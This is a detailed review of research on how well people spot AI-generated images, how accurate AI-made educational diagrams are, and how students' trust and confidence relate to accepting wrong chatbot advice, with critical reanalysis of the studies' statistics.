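How well people detect AI images depends so much on which images they see that no single number can describe it. Högemann and colleagues' participants identified 86.7% of the images from one generator, Kolors, but only 29.0% of those from another, FLUX.1-dev. Their average confidence was only slightly lower for FLUX.1-dev (65 out of 100, compared with 71 for Kolors), so they had little idea that they were missing most of these images. Their more confident answers about FLUX.1-dev images were also less likely to be right.

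Newer generators don't always make AI faces harder to spot. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Before training, people judging one image at a time were correct about 57% of the time when the AI faces came from StyleGAN2, a 2020 model, compared with about 78% for faces made through GPT-5 and 89% for those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. This study and Kim and Kim's took their real photographs from the same collection of Flickr portraits, and ordinary snapshots may be unusually easy to tell from polished AI faces.

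Guo and colleagues also recorded each generator's flaws in samples of 100 images. In more than half of the StyleGAN2 images with earrings, the left and right earrings did not match. The GPT-5 images had no visible errors in teeth, eyes, jewellery, clothing or glasses, but more than half looked too perfect. Participants in Högemann and colleagues' study likewise described newer images as "too perfect".

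Better models have thus removed some, but not all, of the cues that Pyae's students used. Högemann and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2025 image model can produce coherent text, so students can no longer rely on garbled lettering to identify an AI-generated image. The painted look remained a useful cue for longer. Among Kim and Kim's phone users, those who said they looked for it scored 2.4 percentage points higher than those who didn't, after adjusting for age, sex and other strategies. The corresponding difference for looking at texture was 4.0 points.

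A misshapen ear is a stronger sign that an image is AI-generated than a polished look, because professional photographers also produce polished pictures and anyone making an AI image can ask for a rougher one. Högemann and colleagues added made-up camera file names to some of their prompts to make the results look more like photographs.

Learning a list of flaws can also make people less accurate. After general training on all five generators that Guo and colleagues studied, people's accuracy on single images fell from 88.0% to 81.2% in the Stable Diffusion test and barely changed in the GPT-5 test. Training specific to GPT-5 raised accuracy from 82.0% to 93.9%, but students rarely know which generator made an image.

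Students could instead ask a chatbot whether an image is AI-generated. Kim and colleagues gave 19 AI models the portraits from the human study, and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, released in July 2026, got 92.8% right, ahead of people in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every AI image but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-generated. Across all 19 models, verdicts changed for about a quarter of the images when the researchers repeated the test with different labelled examples. A chatbot's verdict is therefore useful evidence, but one answer isn't enough to dismiss a photograph as AI-generated.

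### Whether the picture is right

A student who recognises a diagram as AI-made still doesn't know whether it is accurate. The best evidence on accuracy comes from experts, mostly in medicine. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 evaluations of AI-generated medical and anatomical images.

Temsah and colleagues (2024) had 33 health professionals rate 110 images of normal hearts and congenital heart disease generated by DALL-E 3, the model ChatGPT used for images at the time. The raters judged 80.8% of the images incorrect or fabricated and 78.1% unusable for teaching. OpenAI has since replaced that model several times, so these figures are out of date.

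More recent audits have found the same kinds of mistakes, though they don't give an error rate for today's best models. Haider and colleagues (2025) examined 736 images of the skull and face from four models, all of which made important errors in details such as the holes that nerves pass through and the places where muscles attach. Albadawi and colleagues (2026) had a radiologist and two anatomists score images of the heart, kidney and brain. Google's Gemini did best on complex structures, but accuracy fell as the anatomy became more complicated. The study included only 12 images, too few to rank the models reliably. Strugala and colleagues (2026) compared six generators and found that accuracy varied widely by generator and body part.

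Tests outside medicine show how quickly the models have improved. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) set 1,000 exam-style drawing tasks, including molecules, geometric figures and musical scores. An image passed only if it met every point in the marking scheme and was almost free of flaws in spelling, logic and readability. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 passed 13.1% of the tasks, its successor GPT-Image-1.5 passed 42.5%, and Google's Nano Banana Pro passed 70.2%. Nano Banana Pro's pass rate varied widely by subject, with 97.6% in history but 55.6% in mathematics.

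The images that still fail are now closer to being right. *GenExam* also reports a score with partial credit, on which GPT-Image-1 averaged 62.2% and Nano Banana Pro 93.0%. Since an image that passes gets full credit, these averages imply that failed images earned about 57% of the marks for GPT-Image-1 and about 77% for Nano Banana Pro. A chemistry student is likely to notice a molecule that is half wrong, but may well miss a single misplaced atom.

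GPT Image 2, a later OpenAI model, has a similar weakness. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) tested it on illustrations like those in natural-science papers. The model scored 0.81 out of 1 for including the required objects and placing them correctly, but 0.57 for the relations between them and 0.39 for the text. Text scored zero if it was missing or differed from the required wording, so the low score doesn't mean that most labels were misspelt. A neatly lettered diagram may lack a label, and a student still learning the subject may not know that it should be there.

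This makes appearance a worse guide to accuracy than it used to be. In 2024, a student who saw garbled lettering on a heart diagram had a reason to doubt the blood vessels too. A newer model will draw the vessels correctly more often, but when it gets one wrong, the lettering may well be perfect. Students who accept every image will therefore accept fewer wrong ones, but the remaining errors will probably be harder for them to spot. This is an inference from the models' results, because the expert audits measure how often images are wrong, not how often students notice.

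Some evidence suggests that learners would struggle to spot errors in AI-generated images. *Learning ophthalmic anatomy with AI-generated visual resource*, a study that used AI images to teach eye anatomy, warns that novices find subtle errors hard to detect without a correct image for comparison. Expertise seems to matter even among specialists. When Yang and colleagues (2025) asked ophthalmologists to rate AI images of the front of the eye, senior ophthalmologists were more critical.

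Asking a chatbot to check a diagram may not help much. In Moin and colleagues' 2024 study of corneal transplant illustrations, human reviewers scored human-made pictures at 97.1% and those from two AI systems at 29.2% and 37.5%. ChatGPT-4o scored the AI pictures considerably higher than the reviewers did. Newer models may be more accurate, but a student can compare the diagram with a textbook figure instead.

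### Doubting real photographs

Students can also mistake a real image for an AI-generated one. Högemann and colleagues' participants did this with about 41% of the real photographs, which came from the free stock photo sites Unsplash and Pixabay. Many stock photos are carefully composed and lit, so people who take polish as a sign of AI will suspect them.

Even students who are good at spotting AI images will mistake many real images for AI when most of the images they see are real. Suppose a student judges 88.5% of both kinds correctly, like the people in their twenties in Kim and colleagues' analysis, and 5 of every 100 images in her sources are AI-made. She will call about 15 images AI, and about 11 of those will be real photographs. If she is writing a history essay, she could discard good evidence while believing she is being careful.

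A more general cynicism about images is harder to measure. *The Role of Self-Efficacy and Intellectual Humility* (2025) describes earlier research in which deepfakes (convincing AI-made fakes) left people uncertain and mistrustful, and examines how people's perceived exposure to deepfakes relates to cynicism about the media. Perceived exposure is an imperfect measure, because people who are already cynical may be more likely to think that what they see is a deepfake.

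AI-generated images may not change people's behaviour much, whatever people feel about them. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. The kind of image made little difference to average demand for the outlet's newsletter. However, participants were poor at remembering where the picture had come from, so they may not have minded the AI image or may not have noticed it. The study also used a single article, so it can't show the effect of seeing fakes for years.

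Teaching students only the signs of a fake could lead them to mistake more real images for AI-generated ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that earlier training had helped people detect deepfakes but not recognise real images as real. The study's own 30-minute session for US government analysts used seven real images and 50 AI-generated ones, and it improved their judgement of both.

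## What do students do when the AI is wrong?

Students seem to follow a chatbot's wrong advice about half the time. This estimate comes from only two sources, a quiz at an American university, described below, and an experiment in which Estonian students accepted 52% of wrong suggestions. Surveys can't provide such a figure because students can't report errors they didn't notice.

### Planting errors

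In their Python experiment, Pitts and colleagues put an error in six of the chatbot's 14 recommendations. Each was either a logical error, such as a wrong loop condition, or a syntax error, such as a missing parenthesis. The 50 students first answered questions about their programming knowledge, their confidence and their attitudes to AI. They then worked through the problems in random order and finally rated the chatbot.

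If a student asked a follow-up question, a live model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered it, so the researchers had less control over what happened next. A student who questioned a flawed recommendation could have received a correction or a second error. Some of the planted errors were also easier to catch than others. Python can't run a line with a missing parenthesis, but a wrong loop condition can produce a believable wrong result.

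Pitts and colleagues report correlations but no average rates, so we know which students accepted more flawed advice but not how much of it they accepted. In the table, a dash means the correlation was not statistically significant.

| Measure | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming self-efficacy (before) | 0.33 | – | −0.31 |
| Programming literacy (before) | 0.37 | – | −0.44 |
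| Need for cognition (before) | 0.37 | – | −0.31 |
| Trust in the chatbot (after) | −0.30 | 0.44 | – |
| Satisfaction with the chatbot (after) | −0.29 | 0.35 | – |

Programming literacy is the students' own rating of their programming knowledge, and need for cognition is a tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. No trait measured before the task had a significant correlation with accepting flawed advice. The stronger programmers differed from the others mainly in rejecting less sound advice, and accepting sound advice also counts as appropriate reliance. Pitts and colleagues take the first column as a sign that knowledge protects students from flawed advice, but the other two columns suggest a different explanation.

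Such traits may still make a difference, and knowledge may well give some protection that the experiment was too small to detect. With 50 students, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, and a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than 40% of the time.

The link between overreliance and trust is firmer, but its cause is unclear. Pitts and colleagues suggest a "false-confidence loop", in which students who trust the chatbot scrutinise it less, accept its errors, feel satisfied and so trust it more. However, they measured trust in this chatbot only once, after the task, and the same correlation could also arise without a loop. Students who spotted the planted errors had good reason to reject them and give the chatbot a low rating, while those who missed them would have seen 14 apparently good recommendations and rated it highly.

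Researchers could test for a loop by measuring trust repeatedly, to see whether it rises before a student accepts the next flawed recommendation. They could also use the random order of the problems. Some students must have seen several sound recommendations first by chance, and if the loop is real, they should have accepted more of the later flawed ones than other students did. Pitts and colleagues don't report that comparison, and they acknowledge that a single session can't show how reliance develops.

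Students had some idea of their own behaviour. Those who said afterwards that they had accepted suggestions too readily tended to have accepted more flawed suggestions (a correlation of 0.36).

### A real quiz

In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to ordinary coursework and planted no errors. In autumn 2023, students on introductory courses at Johns Hopkins University met weekly to work on problems together. For the first 30 minutes of three sessions, the researchers gave them a short quiz to work on with ChatGPT-4 instead of each other. The data cover 315 conversations, each between one student and ChatGPT about one quiz problem, in subjects from physics to economics.

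Teaching assistants graded the quiz answers. Another model, GPT-4o, labelled each conversation by whether what ChatGPT said was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, and whether the student followed it. The table groups the resulting categories.

| ChatGPT's advice | Conversations | Student followed it | Student didn't follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | 212 | 131 (65 got the problem right) | 81 (35 got it right) |
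| Right but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (1 got it right) | 45 (6 got it right) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (17 got it right) | 26 (9 got it right) |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not overrely on AI. They point out that students failed a problem after ignoring right advice in 46 conversations, while far fewer failed after following wrong advice. But ChatGPT gave right and relevant advice almost four times as often as wrong advice, so students had many more chances to ignore right advice than to follow wrong advice. The failure rates were almost equal. Students ignored right advice and failed in 22% of the conversations where they received it, and followed wrong advice and failed in 23% of the conversations where they received it.

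Across all cases, whatever the final answer, students followed right and relevant advice 62% of the time and wrong advice 54% of the time. The difference (d′ of about 0.2) is small enough to be due to chance, so the data don't show that these students could tell right advice from wrong.

The correctness labels also need some caution. Students who followed wrong advice solved the problem 57% of the time, compared with 50% for those who followed right advice, which makes little sense if "wrong" means that the advice pointed to a wrong answer. This may be because one false or contradictory statement was enough for a whole conversation to be labelled "wrong" under the labelling instructions, so a student could still take a correct formula from it. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human ones more than 85% of the time, but on fewer than 30 test cases. If one correctness label in ten was wrong, about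 31 conversations would be mislabelled, more than half the number labelled "wrong".

The most common outcome, seen in 66 conversations, was that students followed correct advice and still got the problem wrong, which is neither overreliance nor underreliance. One student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy, and ChatGPT gave it correctly. The student then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently using a temperature in Celsius where the formula needs kelvin. Even perfect judgement of ChatGPT's answer wouldn't have helped, because the student made the mistake when applying it. Other students got nothing useful because they left out the problem, such as one who asked only whether "this" could be solved with L'Hôpital's rule.

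These students were also new to ChatGPT and used to getting help from people. Of the 216 students the researchers assigned to use it, 34 never did, and almost half of the rest tried it on only one problem. Students today probably turn to AI more readily, so the study is a better guide to how students handled advice in 2023 than to how often they seek it now.

### Why the laboratory and the classroom differ

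Pitts and colleagues put errors in 43% of the AI's recommendations, whereas ChatGPT was wrong in about 18% of the quiz conversations. Current models make far fewer mistakes on many short tasks. Rare errors are probably harder to catch, so in this respect laboratory experiments may underestimate how readily students accept a good model's errors.

Low stakes probably make students less likely to check the AI's answers. The Python students earned extra credit for taking part, so a wrong answer had few consequences for them. Students submitting graded work have more reason to check, although a deadline can leave them less time to do it.

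Students in the laboratory also received a recommendation for every problem, while on the quiz, students could ignore ChatGPT or ask it about a single step. This freedom makes it easier to avoid bad advice, but it also affects who asks for advice. A student who already knows how to solve a problem has little reason to open the chatbot, so the students who consult it will often be those least able to spot its mistakes. A laboratory acceptance rate therefore can't be applied directly to coursework, where the true rate could be higher or lower.

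When students can choose where to get help, their reasons may also have little to do with accuracy. One such reason, which came up in Pal and colleagues' interviews, is the fear of looking incompetent. For each electrical engineering question, Pal and colleagues prepared one correct and one incorrect explanation from a human source, and one of each from an AI. One incorrect AI explanation was that increasing the current dims an LED. Participants compared pairs of explanations, first without source labels and later with labels that were sometimes swapped.

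Pal and colleagues came close to running a staged-error experiment, but they report themes from the interviews, not how often participants preferred a wrong explanation or changed their minds because of a label. The students described their own reliance on AI, and one said they used it "way more than I probably should" despite knowing that it makes mistakes. Better calibrated trust could change which answers these students accept, but it wouldn't change the privacy and constant availability that drew them to AI.

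### Cognitive surrender

Larger experiments outside coursework show more clearly how wrong advice affects people's answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 participants questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting but wrong intuitive answers. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot but were free to give any answer. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the chatbot accurate on some questions and faulty on others, so its error rate does not indicate how often a normal chatbot fails on such puzzles.

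Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first of three experiments, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The 15-point loss understates how often people followed bad advice, because some of those who followed it would have been wrong anyway. Using the chatbot also made participants more confident, even when it had misled them. Time pressure didn't remove the pattern, and neither did paying people for right answers and telling them how they had done.

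Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and distinguish it from deliberate cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator. But accuracy alone doesn't measure how much participants scrutinized an answer. A participant who thought hard about a faulty explanation and found it convincing would give the same wrong answer as one who copied it without thinking.

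Access to the chatbot would also usually help. If the gain from correct advice and the loss from wrong advice stayed the same however often the chatbot was right, access would raise scores as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. At 97% accuracy, the average gain would be almost 24 points. Participants who took its advice were therefore doing something that improves scores with most chatbots, and the experiment measures how much scores fall when the advice is wrong.

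Participants who trusted AI more surrendered more often, as did those with a lower need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) or lower fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems). *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found that low need for cognition was more clearly linked with being persuaded than any other part of a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. These results support the idea that enjoying effortful thinking offers some protection, which the small Python experiment could not establish.

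### Saying "I don't know"

A wrong answer from AI can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that are seldom described online and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. In one experiment, they supplied only wrong answers generated in advance.

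The table shows how often people declined to answer without and with access to AI. When money was at stake, they won ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | No money: without AI | No money: with AI | Money: without AI | Money: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live model | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, prepared wrong answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
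| 2, participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3, reminder of the stakes before each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4, advice appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment, without money at stake, people were right 28% of the time on their own but only 10% with AI. Yet their average confidence was 75.9 with AI and 29.6 without it. Money made people slightly more careful. In the third experiment, it led them to ask for advice on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3, and raised their accuracy with AI from 11% to 16%. But most still answered when they should have declined. In the second experiment, people with AI and money at stake declined 2% of questions and were right on only 17%, which works out at a loss of about six cents a question.

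Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was wrong. It was, but participants didn't know it would be, and many will have had good experiences with chatbots. More capable models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiment shows that people's defences are weak against an unreliable model that seems reliable. It can't show whether they would keep trusting a model after catching its mistakes.

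Neither set of experiments involved coursework. Shaw and Nave's puzzles resemble mathematics or physics problems, because a careful person can detect a wrong answer by working through the problem. A film detail is more like a date or a page reference, which a student can check only by looking it up. Students may do better than these participants because they can open a textbook and stand to lose more than ten cents. Those still learning a subject may also do worse, because the material is new to them.

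Coursework also gives students less reason to say "I don't know". Most assignments give no marks for a blank and deduct none for a wrong answer, so students usually lose no marks by submitting the chatbot's guess. The greater harm may be to their learning, because a confident answer from AI can keep them from noticing what they don't know and looking it up.

### When there is no single answer to accept

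All of this evidence comes from questions with right answers. Someone writing an essay with AI may ask for an outline, reject half of it, paste in a paragraph and rewrite the ending, so there is no single recommendation to score. Hossain and Nawmi therefore distinguish four types of reliance on AI in writing, based on how much of the thinking students do themselves and how much of the writing they leave to the AI.

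| Type | What the student does | Students with this as their main type |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Plans how to use AI and checks what it produces | 34.3% |
| Instrumental | Hands over limited jobs, such as rephrasing a sentence | 30.9% |
| Dialogic | Develops ideas in conversation with AI but decides what to write | 30.4% |
| Dependent | Hands over most of the work, including the ideas, and accepts the text with little scrutiny | 4.5% |

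Hossain and Nawmi derived the types from theories of learning and writing, then wrote questionnaire items for each. One item for dependent reliance is about accepting AI output by default even when the student could have written the section. Three faculty members reviewed the items, and 382 undergraduates at an American university then rated the final 20 from 1 to 7.

Hossain and Nawmi then tested whether students gave similar answers to items meant to measure the same thing. The four types did not fit the answers well, scoring 0.795 on a standard index of fit where 0.90 is the usual minimum. The score rose to 0.916 when the researchers split strategic reliance into planning and checking. Students agreed much more with the statements about checking AI output (an average of 5.1) than with those about planning its use (3.5), so a student who checks doesn't necessarily plan.

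More surprisingly, checking and dependent reliance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.09. Hossain and Nawmi present this as evidence that the two are opposites, but opposites should have a strongly negative correlation, especially when one set of items is about verifying facts and the other includes rarely questioning AI's accuracy. Some students may check one assignment and copy the next, and all 14 students the researchers interviewed described more than one type of reliance. Others may tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which would hide a negative relationship.

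The interviews also suggest that students underreport their dependence on AI. Seven of the 14 described handing over large parts of their work to AI, but always as something they used to do. One had used it for almost all assignments before realising that they weren't learning anything. These students may all have changed their habits, but a past habit is also easier to admit than a current one.

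The shares in the table come from *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026). The study appears to use the same 382 students, so it isn't independent confirmation of the types. It assigns each student to the type on which they scored highest, which makes the strategic group look more impressive than it is, because the group can include students who refuse to use AI as well as those who use it and check the result. In written comments, 47 students said they avoided AI on principle, and Hossain acknowledges that such students show up on the scale as weakly strategic. They could make up as much as a third of the 131 students in the strategic group.

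Hossain found that AI literacy was the best predictor of a student's type. A student who rated their literacy one point higher on the seven-point scale had about a ninth of the odds of being dependent rather than strategic, with other factors held equal. The size of this effect is very uncertain because the dependent group had only 17 students. The measures also overlap, since a student who agrees that they can detect errors in AI text (literacy) will probably also agree that they check it (strategic reliance).

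How heavily students relied on AI depended more on whether they thought it was useful and expected to succeed with it than on their AI literacy. Hossain concludes that these beliefs determine how much students rely on AI, while literacy determines how they rely on it, and that each needs its own kind of teaching. But the beliefs were also linked to how students relied on AI, since each extra point on the scale for them roughly doubled the odds that a student was instrumental, dialogic or dependent instead of strategic.

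All 14 interviewees had encountered citations made up by AI, and they mostly learned to check by trial and error. One mechanical engineering student said he now expects AI to be wrong and goes back to the textbook to try to disprove it. Neither paper examined what ended up in the students' essays. Researchers could test how common checking is by planting false claims in an AI draft and counting how many remain in the finished essay.

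## Do high trust and high confidence lead to overreliance?

Students who trust AI more tend to use it more. In the Python experiment by Pitts and colleagues, students who gave the chatbot higher trust ratings had also accepted more of its errors. Whether confidence increases overreliance depends on what the student is confident about. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires about habits, which can show who uses AI heavily or feels dependent on it, but not who accepts wrong answers.

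### What confidence could do

Students need knowledge of a subject to notice AI errors. Confidence could also protect them by giving them a reason to keep their own answers, but without knowledge it only makes them less willing to accept any AI answer, so they reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Suppose a student believes that she gets 90% of questions right and the chatbot gets 80%, so she keeps her own answer whenever they disagree. If she is right about the chatbot but actually gets only 60% right herself, she scores 60% instead of the 80% she would have scored by accepting all its answers.

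Confidence in using AI could do harm, because students who think they write good prompts may use it for more of their work and check its output less. But experience with a tool can also teach people where it fails.

Low academic confidence could also lead to heavy reliance. A student who expects to fail an essay has more to gain from having AI write it, and may be less able to judge the result.

These findings could all be true, since a student can be confident about prompting but not about calculus. Studies that measure only one kind of confidence, such as Pyae's study of image tools, are therefore incomplete. There is little direct evidence that confidence in a subject protects students from overreliance. In the Python experiment, students with more programming self-efficacy rejected sound advice less often but did not accept significantly fewer errors.

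### Trust, routine use and reflection

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey on trust. Between April and June 2025, 299 STEM students at five North American universities rated how much they trusted generative AI and how routinely they used it in coursework. They also rated three of their own habits of thought: reflection (monitoring their understanding and noticing gaps in it), need for understanding (wanting to know why something works), and critical thinking (questioning evidence and considering alternatives).

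Choudhuri and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which trust leads to routine use, and routine use weakens the three habits.

| Link in the model | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Trust to routine use | 0.64 |
| Routine use to reflection | −0.66 |
| Routine use to critical thinking | −0.41 |
| Routine use to need for understanding | −0.21 |

The coefficients are in standard deviations. If one student's trust is a standard deviation higher than another's, the model predicts that her use will be 0.64 standard deviations higher, other traits being equal. Multiplying the first two coefficients gives the indirect link between trust and reflection:

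0.64 × (−0.66) = −0.42

The model therefore predicts that the more trusting student will score 0.42 standard deviations lower on reflection because she uses AI more. If reflection scores follow a normal curve, that is the difference between the 50th and 34th percentiles.

The paper reports this indirect link as −0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to −0.45. The interval contains neither figure, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The corresponding products for critical thinking (−0.26) and need for understanding (−0.13) match the printed values, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size.

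A one-time survey can't show that trust caused the lower reflection. Students who dislike reflecting may turn to AI more often, then come to trust it because it gets their work done. In a simple chain of three measures, the product of the links is the same in both directions, so it can't show which way the influence runs. A third factor, such as boredom with a compulsory course, could also lead students to reflect less and use AI more, regardless of how much they trust it. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they report associations, although they often describe them as effects.

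They also conclude that trust affects students' habits of thought only by increasing routine use, but one of their own comparisons casts doubt on this. When they divided the students into heavier and lighter users, the more trusting students in each group reported weaker habits of thought. If the conclusion were right, students who used AI equally should reflect about equally, whatever their trust. With only two groups, the more trusting students may still have been the heavier users within each. But trusting students may also think less about each answer they get, which would be closer to overreliance.

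The survey can't show whether high trust and high confidence lead to overreliance, because the students never judged an AI answer. Students who reflect little might accept errors, or they might learn less even when every answer is right.

Choudhuri and colleagues also measured computer self-efficacy, which is confidence in using technology and so is closer to AI self-efficacy than to academic self-efficacy. Students with more of this confidence reported more routine use and, through that use, less reflection (−0.17), critical thinking (−0.14) and need for understanding (−0.12). The same was true of students who enjoyed technology or tolerated risk well. The researchers find this worrying because these traits are usually valued in technical courses.

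However, the published figures for computer self-efficacy look too large. The confidence interval for its link with use runs from 0.06 to 0.14. Even the top of that range, multiplied by −0.66, gives −0.09 for reflection, about half the published figure. The survey therefore supports a link between confidence with technology and heavier use, but a small one compared with the link between trust and use.

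The links in the model did not differ significantly for students with more experience of AI or for those further into their degrees, so students may not become more careful simply by using the tools for longer.

Being well organised may not protect students from trusting AI too much. Galindo-Domínguez and colleagues studied 404 education students at the University of the Basque Country, with an average age of 20. According to EHU's *Self-regulation is key to lowering overconfidence in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), students with clearer goals trusted AI's answers more, while those who persevered and learned from mistakes trusted them less. Galindo-Domínguez suggests that students with clear goals use AI to reach them faster. That is plausible, since students with a plan and a deadline have good reason to save time. Students who are used to correcting their own mistakes may expect a chatbot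 to make some too.

EHU reports the direction of these links but not their strength, so they could be weak. Its "overconfidence" means trust in AI's answers, and it does not describe any test that used answers known to be wrong.

### Academic confidence and dependence

Studies have found opposite links between academic self-efficacy and AI dependence. The clearest negative link comes from *The relationship between academic self-efficacy and GenAI dependence among college students* (Zhang, 2026), which surveyed 428 students at five universities in eastern China. Students answered questions about their academic confidence and stress, and three weeks later about how useful they found AI and how dependent they were on it. Those with more academic confidence reported less dependence, with a correlation of −0.42.

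According to Zhang, students who doubt their ability feel more stress, which leads them to find AI more useful and come to depend on it. The direct link between confidence and dependence was −0.23 after accounting for stress and perceived usefulness. Zhang attributes about 40% of the overall link to these two factors, but this calculation seems to mix standardised and unstandardised figures. Multiplying the standardised coefficients gives a share of nearly half.

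The three-week gap does little to show whether low confidence led to dependence, because Zhang measured dependence only in the second questionnaire. Students could have been dependent on AI well before the first, and relying on it may have lowered their confidence. Zhang also separates dependence from overreliance, since the scale covers things like feeling anxious without AI but not the accuracy of students' decisions.

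Alqahtani (2026), in *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students*, found that among 227 students at three public universities in Riyadh, those who reported more dependence on AI also reported more academic confidence. The coefficient was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.39) after adjusting for daily AI use, gender, age, year and subject. Yet students who used AI for one to four hours a day were less confident than those who used it for less than an hour, which suggests that feeling dependent on AI is different from spending a lot of time with it.

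The positive link is surprising because the dependence questions covered difficulty completing work without AI and lower confidence without its confirmation. One possible reason is that some people choose high ratings whatever the question. A high rating meant more dependence on one scale and more confidence on the other, so this habit would raise the correlation. It would have affected Zhang's results less because the students in that study answered the two sets of questions three weeks apart.

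A third survey found almost no link between academic confidence and dependence on AI (a correlation of −0.06). In *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?*, Liu, Zhuang and Wang (2026) surveyed 229 students at two Chinese universities immediately after the students wrote a literature review in class, where they could use AI if they labelled what it wrote. Dependence was more closely related to academic stress (0.31) and trust in AI (0.21) when other factors were taken into account.

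These writing students also don't fit Zhang's explanation. The more confident ones reported more stress (a correlation of 0.38), whereas Zhang found a correlation of −0.40. In the full model of the writing course, the link between confidence and stress was close to zero. Stress may therefore make students more dependent even when it comes from something other than low confidence, such as deadlines and heavy workloads, which affect confident students too.

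The writing-course result for AI literacy is less secure. Liu and colleagues report that students with higher AI literacy were less dependent, with a coefficient of −0.20. But the simple correlation was −0.006, so the link appeared only after they adjusted for the other measures. Their interviews with eight students also showed confidence in one's own self-control, which the questionnaire did not measure. One student expected not to become dependent because they used AI only in theoretical courses. Another mixed text from several chatbots and rearranged it, which may disguise where the text came from but does not correct it.

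In *Psychological predictors of continued ChatGPT use among university students*, Hu (2026) surveyed 450 Chinese students who already used ChatGPT and measured their use of it rather than their dependence on it. More academically confident students used it more and intended more strongly to continue (a correlation of 0.49). Hu argues that students judge their ability with all their resources in mind, including any AI they trust. A student may therefore feel capable of completing an essay because she knows ChatGPT will help.

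This could explain much of the disagreement, since the surveys asked about academic confidence in different ways.

| Study | What students were confident of | Measured against | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Doing well through their own efforts | Dependence | −0.42 |
| Liu and colleagues | Getting good grades | Dependence | −0.06 |
| Alqahtani | Meeting academic demands | Dependence | 0.25, adjusted |
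| Hu | Completing work to a high standard | Continued use | 0.49 |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | Using technology | Routine use | 0.06 to 0.14, adjusted |

Only Zhang's scale had items that were clearly about working independently. A student who can't write an essay alone but always gets good marks with AI should score low on that scale but could score high on the three below it. Students who are confident they can work alone would then tend to be less dependent on AI, while those who are confident they can get the work done could tend to be more dependent on it.

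The national setting is a less convincing explanation, because results also differ among studies of Chinese students. Alqahtani cites one study of 1,142 undergraduates that found a negative link and another that found a positive one. Researchers could test directly whether the wording matters by asking the same students how confident they are of passing their courses with AI and without it.

AI help may itself raise students' confidence. Alqahtani describes a study of 200 science and engineering undergraduates in which those who did a writing task with AI tutoring reported higher self-efficacy than those who had traditional support. This gain is welcome if their writing also improved, but otherwise they are likely to do worse than they expect in an exam without AI.

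### Overestimating one's own work

Experiments at Aalto University in Finland show how much people can overestimate their performance when they use AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 American adults 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to send ChatGPT-4o at least one message about each problem before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

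Participants who used AI scored about three points higher than people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* gives the average estimate as about 17 out of 20 and the average score as about 13.

A second experiment with 452 people produced the same pattern. This time Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group without AI and offered people money for judging their performance accurately. People still overestimated their scores, so the lack of an incentive to be careful evidently wasn't the only reason they did so.

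Without AI, weaker performers usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. Some researchers consider it partly a statistical artefact. In the first experiment, the effect disappeared when people used AI, and strong and weak performers both overestimated their scores. Similar help may have made everyone's work feel similarly good. Shaw and Nave's participants also became more confident when they used a chatbot, even when it misled them.

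The way participants used ChatGPT probably contributed to their overestimates. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most people rarely sent more than one message per problem, and often pasted in the question and accepted the answer. Someone who does this instead of working through the problem doesn't notice where she would have got stuck, so she has little to judge the answer by except how convincing it sounds.

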